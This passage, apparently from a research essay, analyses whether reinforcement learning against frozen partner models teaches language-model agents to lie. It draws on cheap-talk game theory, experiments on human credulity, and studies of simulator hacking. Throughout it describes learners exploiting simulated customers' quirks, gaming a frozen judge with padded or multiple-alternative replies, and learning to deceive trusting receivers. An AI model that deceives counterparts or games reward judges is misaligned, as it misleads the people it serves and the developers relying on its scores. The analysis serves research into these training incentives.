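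Wolitzky points out that in games like these, the sender's messages would probably depend on its small private preferences instead of the facts. If the seller earns a slightly higher commission on one good, its best response to the frozen buyer is to recommend that good every time.

### Receivers who bind themselves to a rule

Since Bengt Holmström's work in 1977, economists have studied receivers who commit to a response rule before the sender speaks. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) compares this case with ordinary cheap talk. Commitment makes more outcomes possible because each response no longer has to be the receiver's best choice when it acts. A frozen partner likewise follows its existing rule, even if another action would serve it better after what it has just heard.

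A fixed rule can make honesty the best response when the players' interests partly agree. Suppose the state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an action equal to the state, and the sender wants one 0.1 higher. In the best equilibrium, the sender reveals only whether the state is above or below 0.3, and the receiver's average squared error is 0.031.

Suppose instead that the receiver commits to adding 0.1 to whatever the sender reports, up to a maximum of 0.9. An honest sender then gets exactly the action it wants for any state up to 0.8 and the closest allowed action above that, so it has no reason to exaggerate. The receiver's error falls to 0.0087, and the sender is better off too. The rule amounts to letting the sender choose any action up to 0.9. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) study arrangements like this, where the uninformed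 party commits to a set of decisions and the informed party picks from it. They find that a simple interval is the best such set when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

A receiver who takes every report at face value does almost as well in this game. The sender adds the 0.1 itself, and the error is 0.0093. The actions are nearly the same under both rules, but the sender lies only under this one. Whether training produces false statements can therefore depend on how the frozen partner translates words into actions, even when that choice hardly affects the payoffs. The credulous receiver also does much better than it would in equilibrium.

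An ordinary receiver would find the generous rule hard to keep. On hearing an honest 0.5, it would rather choose 0.5 than 0.6, and if it did so regularly, the sender would start reporting 0.6. Kuzmics (2025) examines a related temptation in repeated cheap talk between an adviser and a decision-maker with conflicting interests. The decision-maker's best outcome is possible in equilibrium, but if the two can renegotiate, no outcome close to it survives. They end up with a compromise instead. For instance, the adviser tells the truth and the decision-maker refrains from using it to full advantage, or the adviser exaggerates and the decision-maker pretends to believe it. A frozen partner can't renegotiate, so it could in principle insist on a better outcome than the compromise.

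The value of commitment depends on the game. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, starts from the standard observation that commitment cannot hurt the player who makes it, since that player can always commit to what it would have done anyway. Hancart also gives conditions under which commitment doesn't help. Several such results concern speakers who can withhold evidence but not invent it. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) traces this work to *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), in which a listener commits to a rule that sets which of two facts to check and when to accept a request.

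*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016) describes a dean who wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. If the dean doesn't commit to a pay policy in advance, professors with good evidence show it and get 90, while those with bad evidence hide it. Everyone who shows nothing gets 50, the average value of that group. Committing to a policy wouldn't help the dean, because the policy would have to pay more for bad evidence than for silence to bring it out, although the silent professors are worth more. In such games, a frozen receiver with the best possible rule does no better than one that decides afresh each time.

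In other games, commitment makes a large difference. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, prove that a listener who can only accept or reject would follow its best rule even without being bound to it, at least when there are finitely many states. They also give an example with three actions in which this fails. The state is 1 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6. In state 1 the speaker can make only statement 1, and in state 2 it can make either statement. The listener gets 1 for the action that matches the state, −1 for the action that matches the other state, and 0 for a neutral third action. The speaker always likes action 1 best and the neutral action least.

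The listener's best rule is to answer statement 2 with action 2 and statement 1 with the neutral action. A speaker in state 2 then prefers to reveal it, and the listener averages 0.6. But only speakers in state 1 now make statement 1, so the listener would do better to switch to action 1 when it hears that statement. If speakers expected this switch, those in state 2 would make statement 1 as well. The listener could then do no better than action 2, which averages 0.2. A frozen listener never switches, so it continues to average 0.6.

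The comparison with a frozen partner isn't exact, because the economists' receiver announces its rule, while a learner has to discover the frozen partner's rule by trial. An online experiment by Glazer and Rubinstein is closer to the learner's situation. According to *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2018), participants tried to persuade a computer without being told its strategy.

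### What a fixed rule cannot do in a single sale

None of these rules helps in the one-shot seller-buyer example. A buyer who is more likely to buy after "good" than after "bad" rewards lies about bad products, and one who is more likely to buy after "bad" rewards lies about good ones. So every fixed rule that responds to the seller's words rewards some false statement, whatever the buyer's level. Payments can change this. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026), both players can also commit to payments, with the receiver committing first, and under suitable payments no sender gains by sending a different message.

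Glazer and Rubinstein (2012) encountered the same problem in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*. Their listener publishes conditions that the speaker's answers must satisfy but cannot verify the answers, so a fully rational speaker can always find answers that pass. In their example, the hostess at a full bar in Tel Aviv told a customer that only people meeting a friend inside could still get in, so the customer claimed to have a friend inside.

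One model assumes that the speaker is bad at inventing lies. The speaker first checks whether the truth meets the listener's conditions. If it doesn't, the speaker changes only the answers that a broken condition points to. The listener can then word the conditions so that these hints lead deserving speakers to a passing answer but don't help the others. Reinforcement learning undermines the assumption that speakers are bad at inventing lies, because a learner that tries thousands of answers will keep the ones that pass, with or without hints.

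A fixed buying rule can do more to encourage honesty when it covers several sales. Suppose the seller earns 1 for selling a bad product and 1.1 for selling a good one, perhaps because good ones bring fewer complaints. In a single sale, it would still lie about a bad product, because it earns 1 if the buyer buys and 0 otherwise. Now suppose the buyer considers ten products, four of them good, asks the seller to recommend exactly four, and buys those. Each false recommendation replaces a true one and reduces the seller's earnings by 0.1, so honesty is strictly the best response.

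*Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (2012) uses a receiver strategy of this type. The receiver takes each of two actions equally often within every block of rounds, and any best reply by the sender is truthful most of the time. The sender may still lie when the states in a block don't fit the quota. In the equilibrium, the receiver keeps to its strategy because the players would otherwise switch to babbling permanently, whereas a frozen receiver would keep to it without that threat.

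*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a different rule. The receiver heeds the sender only if the sender's signalling scheme as a whole gives it a satisfactory payoff. Otherwise it ignores the signals and acts on its prior. In the paper, the sender reveals the whole scheme beforehand. A frozen language model sees only the current conversation, so it would have to infer the scheme from what the sender has said so far.

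### Suspicion within one conversation

A language model with frozen weights can make such inferences. Its response rule is fixed, but its beliefs can change during a conversation, so it may answer the same claim differently at the start than after ten dubious statements.

Suppose a seller offers ten products one after another, and the frozen buyer never finds out how good they were. The buyer starts out 90 per cent sure that the seller is honest, and gives a 10 per cent chance that the seller calls everything good. An honest seller says "good" 40 per cent of the time, so by Bayes's rule each "good" multiplies the odds that the seller is dishonest by 2.5. After the first "good", the buyer puts the chance that the product is good at 87 per cent. If the seller keeps saying "good", that chance falls to 75, 62, 51 and then 45 per cent for the next four products. The buyer refuses the fifth product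 and all the later ones. A seller who always says "good" therefore makes four sales, about as many as an honest seller would.

The buyer's suspicion makes the crudest lie unprofitable, but honesty still isn't the seller's best response. This buyer thinks a dishonest seller never says "bad", so a seller can remove the suspicion by calling one product bad at the start, and then sell the other nine. Sobel's 1985 model describes a similar reputation strategy on a larger scale. The buyer also begins each new conversation at 90 per cent trust again. A buyer who allowed for subtler liars would be harder to satisfy, but its rule would also be fixed, and training would lead the seller to whatever show of honesty satisfied it.

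Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023), in *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, provide some evidence that models can reason about another player without changing their weights. They put worked examples in the prompt, showing how to search through possible moves, assign values to outcomes and keep track of beliefs. With examples of search and valuation, a model found the best response in all 35 new simultaneous two-player games, compared with 29 per cent when given only the question. In two-stage games the success rate rose from 30 to 90 per cent. The prompt also determined what the model assumed about its opponent, which in these tests was a naive level-0 player. In the book-hat-ball negotiation game, examples showed the model how to infer which items a player valued from that player's repeated choices.

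So the same frozen weights can play at different levels under different instructions. But inferring that someone likes books is easier than noticing that they are lying about it. Piche and colleagues' frozen partner, for example, accepted the false claim that scissors beat rock.

### How developers come to have the partners they have

A defender of the equivalence can grant that a frozen partner could be at any level, but reply that most partners in use were not chosen for their scepticism. Lewis and colleagues froze theirs to keep the English intelligible, and Piche and colleagues set theirs to reason only briefly. A developer who wants a simulated customer would naturally aim for realism and low cost, and a model trained to be helpful is a convenient place to start.

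The need for a learning signal also selects against sceptical partners. A developer who tries a partner that refuses everything will see a flat reward curve and probably replace the partner. The partners that remain respond to what the learner says, and in a one-shot sale every responsive partner rewards some lie. If the partner interprets words in the ordinary way, it rewards the learner for calling a bad product good.

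Rules that reward honesty also have to be designed. The generous receiver has to know that the sender's bias is 0.1, and the buyer with the quota has to know that about four products in ten are good. Hancart's observation that commitment cannot hurt applies to a player who picks its own rule, whereas a frozen partner keeps the rule it learned in earlier training. That rule can hurt it. The frozen believer, for example, would do better to refuse everything.

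## The case that training exploits a network's quirks, not its trust

Believers, Inverters and buyers who always refuse all treat a message as a claim about the product, even if only to discount it. A neural network's response rule covers every possible string of words, so the network can answer two messages that make the same claim differently because one is longer, more polite or contains a certain phrase. Such a regularity is a *quirk* if it does not depend on whether the network believes what it reads. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, so a learner may exploit a quirk without the partner ever believing a lie. If that is what usually happens, a frozen partner is not equivalent to a receiver at level 0 or any other level.

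This argument is also a reconstruction, because the works behind it mostly address poor performance with new partners, not lying. The general warning comes from *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* (Lin and Tomlin, 2025). Most of the evidence comes from experiments that train a model with one simulated user and test it with others, including those in *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026).

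### A buyer who responds to a phrase

Suppose the frozen buyer purchases whenever the seller's message contains the words "take your time" and refuses otherwise. These words make no claim about the product. When the product is bad, a seller who includes them makes the sale whether the rest of the message admits this or calls the product good. Either way the seller earns 1, the maximum in this game, so the reward does not determine whether the trained seller tells the truth.

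A level-0 receiver cannot behave like this because, unlike the phrase buyer, it responds with the same probabilities to any two messages with the same literal meaning.

A real network might respond to both meaning and wording, as a second hypothetical buyer does. This buyer purchases 10 per cent of the time by default. Calling the product "good" adds 50 percentage points, and the phrase adds 40. The table gives the chance of selling a bad product to each buyer.

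| Message about a bad product | Buyer who responds only to the phrase | Buyer who responds to both |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0% | 10% |
| Truth with the phrase | 100% | 50% |
| Lie | 0% | 60% |
| Lie with the phrase | 100% | 100% |

The best message for the second buyer contains both the phrase and the lie, and leaving out the lie halves the seller's sales of bad products. A quirk therefore removes the reward for lying only when the seller can exploit it to sell as many bad products without the lie as with it.

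With the first buyer, the seller's honesty depends on the starting model. All messages with the phrase earn the same reward, so the penalty for drifting from that model keeps their relative proportions the same. If 1 per cent of the starting model's messages with the phrase were lies about a bad product, 1 per cent of the trained model's will be too.

Training can still make the model lie more if the starting model tends to use the phrase when it lies. Suppose 10 per cent of its messages about bad products contain the phrase, and half of those are lies, compared with 1 per cent of the messages without it. The model then lies in about 6 per cent of its messages about bad products. Once training has put the phrase into nearly every message, that share rises to about 50 per cent, although no sale ever depended on a lie.

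The phrase that exploits the quirk can also be a claim. Suppose the buyer responds to "five-year warranty", and only good products have one. The seller learns to promise a warranty on bad products as well. This is a lie in Sobel's sense even if the buyer would respond the same way to "no five-year warranty". Training that exploits a quirk can therefore still produce a habit of making false statements, which the next buyer may read and believe.

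Some partners reward both lies and honest messages that contain a particular phrase. A buyer might, for example, always purchase after hearing either "good" or "take your time". Suppose that, when the product is bad, the starting model lies by saying "good" 1 per cent of the time and tells the truth but happens to include "take your time" 0.1 per cent of the time. Training keeps this ten-to-one ratio because both messages always make a sale. With β, the weight of the penalty, at 0.1, the trained model lies about 91 per cent of the time and uses the honest message about 9 per cent of the time. If "good" made a sale only 60 per cent of the time, the trained model would lie about 15 per cent of the time and use the honest message about 81 per cent of the time.

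Whether training exploits trust or a quirk depends on how often the starting model produces each kind of message and how well each kind works. The model is more likely to produce a familiar lie than a particular arbitrary phrase, but a large network may have many quirks, and the learner needs to find only one.

### Why a language model might have quirks

Lin and Tomlin argue that reinforcement learning pushes a model to exploit any unrealistic feature of a simulated user. If some adversarial wording coerces the simulated user into cooperating, training on a large enough scale will find it, even if no person would respond that way. In one of their examples, a tutor trains with a language model playing a beginner at linear algebra. The simulated student understands every explanation immediately, so the tutor has no reason to learn to explain well.

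Lin and Tomlin also doubt that language models have beliefs in the ordinary sense. Several models answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, although they could explain how to compare decimals in other contexts. Lin and Tomlin attribute this error to the models recalling Bible verses or section headings, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. They suspect that new text influences a model less by giving it reasons than by steering it towards certain patterns in its training data. If so, a successful sales pitch may not exploit anything that should be called trust.

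Another example in the essay is harder to classify. A simulated shopper who wants a first espresso machine readily accepts a reasonable one when the assistant says that reviews recommend it for beginners. Lin and Tomlin blame weak goals, since the model will never have to clean the machine, but a trusting shopper would also accept it. A lie about the reviews would have worked if the remark made the difference, but would have gained nothing if the shopper would have accepted the machine anyway.

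### Training with a predictable customer

Zeng and colleagues, at Baidu and Tsinghua University, tested directly for what they call "user simulator hacking". Their customer-service agents must talk to a simulated customer, find out what the customer wants and change database records without breaking company rules. The reward depends on how closely the database matches the correct final state.

The researchers trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, one with the customer's temperature set to 0.1 and the other with it set to 1.0. *Temperature* controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. If a model gives two options probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.1 changes them to about 98 and 2. The low-temperature customer has the same weights but is far more predictable.

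The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards in training and improved faster. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer. The first agent's retail score stayed high with DeepSeek-V3.2, but with GPT-4.1 it peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained at temperature 1.0 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the first.

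Both customers had the same tasks, so unfamiliar tasks cannot explain the fall. Zeng and colleagues infer that the agent learned to phrase its questions in ways that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. Such wordings would be quirks in the strict sense, because they make the customer more forthcoming without telling it anything false.

The difference between the two temperatures does not by itself favour quirks over trust, because a low temperature also makes trust easier to exploit. If buying and refusing are each a single word, a buyer who purchases 60 per cent of the time after "good" and 40 per cent after "bad" at temperature 1 would purchase about 98 and 2 per cent of the time at 0.1. The gain from each lie would rise from 0.2 to about 0.97. The test with GPT-4.1 is stronger evidence, because a strategy that relied on ordinary trust should also have worked on a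 second customer who was just as trusting.

Researchers had noticed by 2005, long before large language models, that dialogue systems which overfit to one simulated user may work badly with another or with people, according to the survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018). *Strength Lies in Differences!* (2024) reports a similar problem in price negotiation, which is closer to the seller's task. A system trained with a single fixed simulator got worse after about 600 interactions. Varying the partner avoided this dependence on one simulator but could make early training unstable.

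### A simulator with one dominant response

Yu and colleagues trace such failures to *simulator collapse*, which they also describe formally. Language models tend towards *mode collapse*, giving their most typical response far too often. According to Yu and colleagues, a learner that trains with such a model overfits to narrow strategies that exploit its dominant mode, and these strategies transfer poorly to other simulators and to people.

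For example, suppose there are two types of customer. One sales tactic works on 90 per cent of the first type and 10 per cent of the second, while another works on 60 per cent of both. If 40 per cent of people belong to the first type, the specialised tactic works on 42 per cent of people and the general one on 60 per cent. But if the simulator used in training behaves like the first type 95 per cent of the time, the specialised tactic succeeds 86 per cent of the time in training, so training selects it even though it works less well on people.

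Yu and colleagues propose two remedies. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the simulator writes out a distribution of possible replies and the reply is drawn from it, which makes unusual replies more common. In *Co-Training*, the learner trains with a population of simulators that also learn. They tested both on customer service, cooperation between agents, and Persuasion for Good, in which one party tries to persuade the other to donate to charity. Compared with training against a single simulator, Verbalized Sampling improved success with unfamiliar partners by up to 9 per cent, and Co-Training raised the gain to 14 per cent. A study with human users found a similar improvement.

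Verbalized Sampling helps even though the simulator's weights stay frozen, which suggests that a narrow range of responses is harmful by itself. Co-Training both adds partners and lets them adapt, so its larger gain could come from either change.

Neither result shows that the learner was exploiting a quirk in the strict sense, because the simulator's dominant mode may be to believe what it is told. Suppose the simulator nearly always believes a made-up statistic about a charity, while people often question it. A persuader that learns to cite the statistic has overfitted to the dominant mode, but it has also learned to lie to a receiver that trusts it.

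### Overfitting without exploitation

A learner may perform poorly with a new partner because it overfitted in training, even if it never exploited the old partner. A learner *exploits* a partner when it earns reward through a defect in that partner's responses, and it *overfits* when its strategy suits its training conversations but not others. For example, a salesperson who has dealt only with polite customers may handle rude ones badly without having taken advantage of anybody.

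The largest human study in this area points mainly to overfitting. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model instructed to play a human. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on the human messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two other language models scored each conversation, and their average score was the reward.

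The researchers then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and pick the better response at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 51 per cent of its comparisons with the starting model, which is indistinguishable from chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58 per cent against the starting model and 57 per cent against the other trained assistant.

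Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulated users that were not used in its training. The judges' scores below are out of 100. Scores in different rows are not directly comparable, because some users are easier to satisfy than others.

| User in the test | Starting model | Trained with role-player | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
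| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| A second fine-tuned user, new to both assistants | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-player does much worse than the other assistant when paired with the fine-tuned users. Even with the role-player, it does no better than the other assistant, which had never trained with that partner. If it had learned to exploit a quirk of the role-player, it should have had an advantage there.

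This pattern fits Suh and colleagues' main explanation, distribution shift. The role-player writes cooperative, well-structured messages, so the assistant trained with it gets little practice with people who are vague, withhold information or become frustrated. In a comparison using a role-player whose opening messages came from real people, the gap between the assistants grew over conversations with the fine-tuned user but stayed roughly constant over those with the role-player.

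Suh and colleagues do not rule out exploitation. They suggest that the assistant trained with the role-player optimised for a narrow range of behaviour specific to that partner. They warn that even the fine-tuned user may become unrealistic when training leads the conversation into unfamiliar territory, and that an assistant could exploit this.

In this experiment, however, the judges gave the reward, so convincing the partner of something earned nothing by itself. The partner could affect the reward only through what it wrote next. When tested with the fine-tuned user, the role-player's assistant scored 12 points above the starting model, but the human participants had no preference between the two. The same judges scored both the training and this test, so part of the gain may reflect quirks of the judges that people do not share. With a different set of judges, on a benchmark of real requests,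 this assistant won 55 per cent of its comparisons with the starting model.

Replacing the role-player with a stronger model of 32 billion parameters brought no significant gain, even with a varied set of personas. Enlarging the fine-tuned user from 14 to 32 billion parameters, however, raised the trained assistant's win rate over the starting model on that benchmark from 68 to 75 per cent. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without behaving more like a person.

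*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) shows that models playing users can be easier to deal with than real users. The same GPT-5.5 agent completed 64 per cent of its customer-service tasks with real users but 82 to 84 per cent when leading commercial models played the customer. Phan and colleagues then built a 9-billion-parameter user model from human conversations and trained it to show habits such as keeping criteria hidden and changing requirements. They trained one agent with a frozen copy of this model and another with a frozen GPT-5.5. Across nine other simulated users, the first agent averaged 29.5 points and the second 26.1. Since both training partners were frozen, the difference came from their response rules.

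A model's performance can drop sharply with new partners even when its training offered no reward to exploit. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a Gemma model that learned by imitating recorded conversations with an ordinary simulated customer. It completed 67.5 per cent of new tasks with that customer, but only 21.3 per cent with customers who were sceptical, impatient, incoherent or confused. Adding conversations with more varied customers to the training data raised these figures to 75 and 25 per cent. Imitation does not reward the model for its effect on the customer, so exploitation cannot explain the original gap. Part of the gap may reflect how hard the difficult customers are to serve.

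### Exploiting a frozen judge

The clearest examples of quirks come from training in which the frozen network itself assigns the reward. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict what a person would say next in a conversation. A frozen copy of the same model compared each prediction with the person's real reply and gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the relevant information.

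The scores rose throughout training, to about 1.8 out of 2 for a model that reasoned before answering and 1.4 for one that did not, but the predictions became much less human. When annotators compared model replies with real ones, they preferred the untrained model's reply 36.5 per cent of the time and never preferred a reply from either trained model. The trained models also assigned the real replies lower probabilities than the untrained model had. The effect was much stronger in the model that reasoned first, so reasoning made the exploitation worse.

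The learners' tricks included writing very long replies, reaffirming details of the conversation, asking needless questions and repeating recent turns word for word. Some put several alternative replies in parentheses, which presumably raised the chance that one would match. Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of the simpler tricks with filters and added a reward based on length, but new tricks appeared.

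All of these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that the researchers did not use in training because of its cost. Before training, the small judge had seemed a reasonable substitute, because its scores on both criteria had a correlation of more than 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 samples. The two models agreed fairly well on ordinary text but less well on text that training had optimised for the small judge. A developer who checks a frozen partner only on ordinary conversations could therefore miss the quirks that training will exploit.

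The weaker effect on Claude Opus 4.5 fits the idea that quirks are specific to a particular network, but it also fits the simpler explanation that stronger models are harder to fool in any way, including by lies. Gandhi and colleagues never trained against the stronger judge, so the result does not show how many quirks training would have found in it.

This judge also differs from the buyer in that it had the correct answer, so the learner had no private information to misreport. Padding a reply with alternatives exploits a crude scoring method but does not give the judge a false belief about the world.

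### Tasks in which lying gains nothing

A defender of the equivalence can accept all these findings and reply that most of the tasks did not reward lying. Zeng and colleagues' agent had to put a database into the state the customer's request called for, so it usually needed the customer to be well informed. Suh and colleagues' assistants helped people write, and the judges knew what each user was trying to achieve. In both cases the players' interests largely agreed, so the agent would have had little reason to lie even to a completely trusting partner. These experiments therefore cannot show that training leaves trust unexploited when the agent could gain by lying.

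The part of training that did transfer gives the reply some support. Zeng and colleagues' first agent improved with GPT-4.1 for at least 600 steps before it declined, so much of what it learned did not depend on DeepSeek-V3.2's peculiarities. If many language models share a readiness to take words at face value, strategies that exploit it would also transfer between them. A fall in performance with a new partner can therefore show that the agent exploited a quirk of the old one, but not whether it also exploited a trust that both partners share.

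Suh and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on simulated users' feedback learned targeted manipulation and deception. A persuader in the charity task could also gain by making things up. Yu and colleagues show that training with one simulator produces narrow strategies, but a narrow strategy can use either true or false appeals.

In negotiation, Lewis and colleagues' agent got its frozen partner to give in by repeating the same demand, which doesn't require the partner to believe anything. Piche and colleagues' frozen partner gave in to the false claim about scissors and rock, and may have believed the claim. Or it may tend to give in to any player who asserts a higher value for the coins, in which case the claim worked like the warranty phrase. With a losing hand, the small model could assert the higher value only by saying something false. Training rewarded the falsehood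 either way, but only the explanation based on belief gives a reason to expect the same lie to work on other trusting partners.

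## How readily language models believe what they are told

How far the models that developers use as partners act on what they are told is a factual question. One instance is whether the frozen partner in Piche and colleagues' coin game believed that scissors beat rock.

In the seller-buyer example, g − b measures how readily the buyer believes the seller. It is the difference between the buyer's chances of buying after "good" and after "bad". When messages and actions are numbers, the equivalent measure is a slope, which is how much the receiver's action rises when the message rises by one. Economists have measured this slope in people, whom simulated users are usually meant to resemble.

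### How far people trust a biased sender

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested Crawford and Sobel's theory on students in Los Angeles. A computer drew a state from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it only to the sender. The sender sent the receiver a number, and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the state, while senders earned most if the action exceeded the state by d, an amount both players knew. No two students were paired more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

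The most informative equilibrium is complete honesty when d is 0.5, but when d is 4 the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the receiver always chooses 5. The table compares the correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those in the experiment. A correlation of 1 means two quantities move together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| d | State and message, equilibrium | State and message, students | Message and action, equilibrium | Message and action, students |
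|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

When interests diverged, the students told more of the truth, and believed more of what they heard, than they would in equilibrium. With d at 4, each extra point in the message raised the action by 0.48 on average. That slope would be 1 for a level-0 receiver and 0 for an equilibrium receiver, so the students as a group were about halfway between.

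However, receivers were not badly fooled. Senders chose the message "9" in 332 of the 580 rounds with d at 4. In those rounds the state averaged 6.0 and the receivers' action averaged 6.6. After "1", the state averaged 2.9 and the action 2.8. Receivers erred most after "5", where the state averaged 3.3 and the action 4.3, because many senders who saw a 1 had added 4 to it. Over all 580 rounds, actions exceeded states by only about 0.6 on average, although senders wanted a gap of 4. Senders were more honest than expected, which justified most of the receivers' trust. Receivers still lost points by trusting too much. They averaged 65.8 points instead of the 71.6 they would have earned in equilibrium, while senders averaged 36.9 instead of 29.5.

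People who behave very differently can produce an average slope of about one half. In one session, 32 students played 31 rounds with d at 4, sometimes as sender and sometimes as receiver. Cai and Wang assigned a type to each student who followed one strategy at least 60 per cent of the time, allowing for errors of one point.

| Receiver's strategy | Students |
|---|---|
| Take the message at face value | 3 |
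| Discount it as an exaggeration by one step | 3 |
| Ignore it and choose 5 | 11 |
| Best-respond to how senders actually behaved | 9 |
| No clear pattern | 6 |

Level-0 receivers therefore exist in practice and not only in other players' beliefs, but fewer than one in ten students was a level-0 receiver. Given how the senders behaved, a receiver would have earned 58 points a round by believing every message, 72 by ignoring every message, and 77 by playing the best response.

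A learner could also gain by lying to receivers who are only partly credulous, as these students were. By Cai and Wang's estimates, a sender trained against the whole group's frozen response rule would earn the most, 50.3 points a round, by sending 7 when the state is 1 and 9 in every other state. Always telling the truth would earn 22.8. Against receivers who believed everything, the best messages for the five states would be 5, 7, 9, 9 and 9, which are closer to the truth. The students' partial distrust therefore makes larger exaggerations worthwhile.

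Receivers' excess trust did not decline with experience. The correlation between message and action was 0.50 in the first five rounds of that session and 0.56 in the last six. Cai and Wang contrast this with a 2001 experiment by Andreas Blume and colleagues, in which receivers became less gullible. Its players completed 60 rounds, met the same opponents repeatedly and saw a summary of other pairs' games after each round.

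The excess trust remained in another session, where Cai and Wang made the sender less of an authority by replacing the sender's information with a random draw 10 per cent of the time, so the students were not simply deferring to an expert. Another explanation is that people judge their opponents correctly but choose carelessly. A model based on this idea predicted a correlation of 0.40 between message and action in the long session, but the actual figure was 0.53. A model that combined a mixture of levels with some random play came closer, at 0.52, although Cai and Wang had to assume how the unclassified students behaved.

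Crawford illustrates the level-k ladder with a five-state game from a follow-up study, *Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009). Sixty students at the California Institute of Technology took part, and a camera tracked some senders' eyes. At the largest bias, where the only equilibrium is again babbling, the correlations between state, message and action were still around 0.3. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found similar behaviour in Taiwan.

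Wang and colleagues classed 18 per cent of senders as level-0 truth-tellers, 25 per cent as level 1, 25 per cent as level 2 and 18 per cent as equilibrium players. The remaining 14 per cent best-responded to the receivers' actual behaviour. Senders at a given level tended to look at the payoffs that reasoning at that level requires. They also looked about five times as long at the payoffs for the true state as at those for any other state, although the receiver did not know which state was true. So senders found it hard to see the game from the receiver's side, even when they were lying. The experiment gives less evidence about listening, because nobody tracked the receivers' eyes or estimated their levels.

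### Trust as a social habit

The level-k account treats excess trust as a failure to think far enough ahead. A rival account holds that people have moral or social reasons to be honest and to expect honesty. The two accounts can fit the same averages, so distinguishing them requires detailed evidence of how individuals behave.

In *An Experimental Study of Truth-Telling in a Sender-Receiver Game*, Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2004) found that players who paid to punish liars were unusually truthful, while the rest behaved as equilibrium predicts. Their later experiment, *Enjoy the Silence* (2009), examined this pattern more closely with 240 students in Maastricht. The sender knew which of two payoff tables applied and could name the right one, name the wrong one or pay a small fee to stay silent. The receiver then chose an action. The players' interests were completely opposed, since one always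 got 5 and the other 1.

In equilibrium, exactly half of the messages are true and nobody pays for silence. In the experiment, 51.7 per cent of messages were true when silence cost 0.1, and 53.9 per cent when it cost 0.5. Only the second figure differed significantly from one half. Senders stayed silent in about 10 per cent of rounds at either price, which is consistent with disliking lying but not wanting to hand over the money.

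In a second version, receivers could reduce both players' payoffs to zero after seeing the outcome. They did so more than 42 per cent of the time after trusting a lie, but only 18 or 4 per cent of the time, depending on the price of silence, after distrusting a true message, although their payoff was equally low in both cases. The frequent punishers told the truth in 88 or 77 per cent of their own messages, compared with about 52 per cent for everyone else. An inability to think ahead would not explain why people who punish lies also avoid telling them.

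Li, Özer and Subramanian compared the two accounts directly in *Are We Strategically Naïve or Guided by Trust and Trustworthiness*. They reanalysed an experiment in which a supplier reports a product's market potential, a number from 10 to 80, and a retailer decides how much to spend on promoting it. The supplier always wants more promotion, whatever the true potential, so in equilibrium the retailer ignores the report and chooses 45. A retailer who believes the report chooses the reported number.

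The accounts predict different response rules. In the trust model, the receiver believes with probability α that a report m is true, and otherwise assumes that the truth lies anywhere between 10 and m. The action is then

a = [(1 + α)m + (1 − α)10] / 2

After a report of 70, a fully trusting receiver chooses 70, one with α at 0.5 chooses 55, and one with no trust chooses 40. The response rises smoothly with the report, whereas a level-k receiver has a threshold. A level-k receiver who expects an ambitious supplier to say 80 ignores a report of 80 and chooses 45, but accepts a report of 79 in full.

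Of the 36 participants in the main sessions, three stayed within two points of complete belief on average. Eleven seemed to believe reports up to some threshold and heavily discount the rest, as level-k reasoning predicts. But when Li and colleagues fitted both models to everyone's decisions, the trust model fit best overall.

This matters less to the equivalence argument than it might seem. A sender trained on reward alone would always report 80 to the trusting receiver and 79 to the level-k receiver just described. Both receivers reward false reports, and one of them does so even though it is not strategically naive. The trust model does, however, undermine the inference that a receiver must be at level 0 if it can be deceived.

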